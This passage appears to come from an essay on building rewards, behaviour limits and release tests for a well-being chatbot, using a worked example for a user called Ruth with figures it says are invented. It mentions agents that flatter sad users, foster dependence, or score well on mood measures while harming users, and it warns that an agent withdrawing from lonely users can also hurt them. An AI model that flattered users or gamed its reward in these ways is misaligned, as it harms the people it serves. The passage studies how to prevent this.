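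Discouraging attachment can also do harm. A commenter on *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to an instruction that Claude be especially careful not to let users become emotionally attached, and worries about people who have no other relationships. An agent that withdrew from them could leave them lonelier. A better target is for the agent to stay friendly and help them find other company. A developer can test this by asking users about their contact with other people over several months.

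Some companies that make companion chatbots have treated attachment as the product's appeal. Kirk and colleagues quote the chief executive of Replika asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and "never criticises you". An agent designed to encourage attachment could easily pass a test of users' mood while exceeding every limit on how much they rely on it.

### A specification for Ruth's agent

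Suppose Ruth chooses a coach, agrees to occasional follow-up questions and records her goal, which is a workload she can manage. The developer could reward each conversation as follows:

R = 0.3 · M + 0.7 · P

M is her estimated mood at the end of the conversation, from 0 to 1, excluding her closing thanks. P is the predicted probability that she will report, a week later, progress towards her goal and no regret about what she did. The usual KL penalty also applies. The weights are a starting point, and the numbers below are invented.

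| Conversation | M | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance only | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Sympathy, then a draft email to her manager | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Blunt criticism | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.51 |

An objective based on mood alone would favour reassurance. Mood still needs some weight, because without it blunt criticism would score far higher than reassurance, and Ruth might not come back to hear the useful part. Each user counts once a week, however many conversations they have, so the agent gains nothing from relief that wears off by the next evening. Conversations with signs of crisis earn no reward and follow a procedure written by clinicians.

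The agent must also stay within fixed limits, whatever its reward.

| Behaviour | Users in the test | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false or unsupported belief | Sad users who are wrong about something | 2% |
| Discouraging contact with other people | Lonely users | 0.5% |
| Leaving out a serious risk | Users who want approval for a dangerous plan | 0.5% |

If the agent makes no mistakes in 149 test conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 2%. The same confidence that the rate is below 0.5% requires 598 conversations without a mistake. Each vulnerable group needs its own set of conversations, and the developer should write new ones for every release so that training cannot adapt to them.

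The outcomes kept out of the reward are life satisfaction and loneliness after three months. For an earlier check, counsellors also compare 400 pairs of conversations after each round of training. Each pair has one conversation from the new version and one from the previous version, and the counsellors don't know which is which. Training stops if the reward has risen but they prefer the new version in fewer than 45% of pairs. If the two versions were equally good, a preference that low would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

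Before a wide release, the developer tests the new version against the model from before any well-being training, in a trial like the one outlined earlier, with 1,600 people completing it in each group. If the developer compared it only with the previous release, small losses could add up. For example, five releases that each lowered life satisfaction by 0.03 standard deviations would lower it by 0.15 in total. The new version passes if the 95% interval for each outcome excludes a harm of 0.1 standard deviations or more. With 1,600 people per group, the measured effect must be no worse than about −0.03 to pass.

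| Reward | Three-month outcomes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Both pass | Release the version and continue training |
| Higher | Either fails | Stop training on this reward, keep the earlier model and investigate |
| No higher | Both pass, and at least one clearly improves | Release the version and revise the reward, which missed the benefit |
| No higher | Neither clearly improves, or either fails | Keep the earlier model |

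This rule will sometimes reject a harmless version. A version that changes neither outcome has a 19% chance of failing on each, and so a 19% to 35% chance of failing on at least one. A version that lowers an outcome by 0.1 has only a 2.5% chance of passing on that outcome, but if the developer submitted 20 such versions, the chance that at least one would pass on it is about 40%. After a rejection, the developer should therefore change the reward or the limits rather than try again with a slightly different training run.
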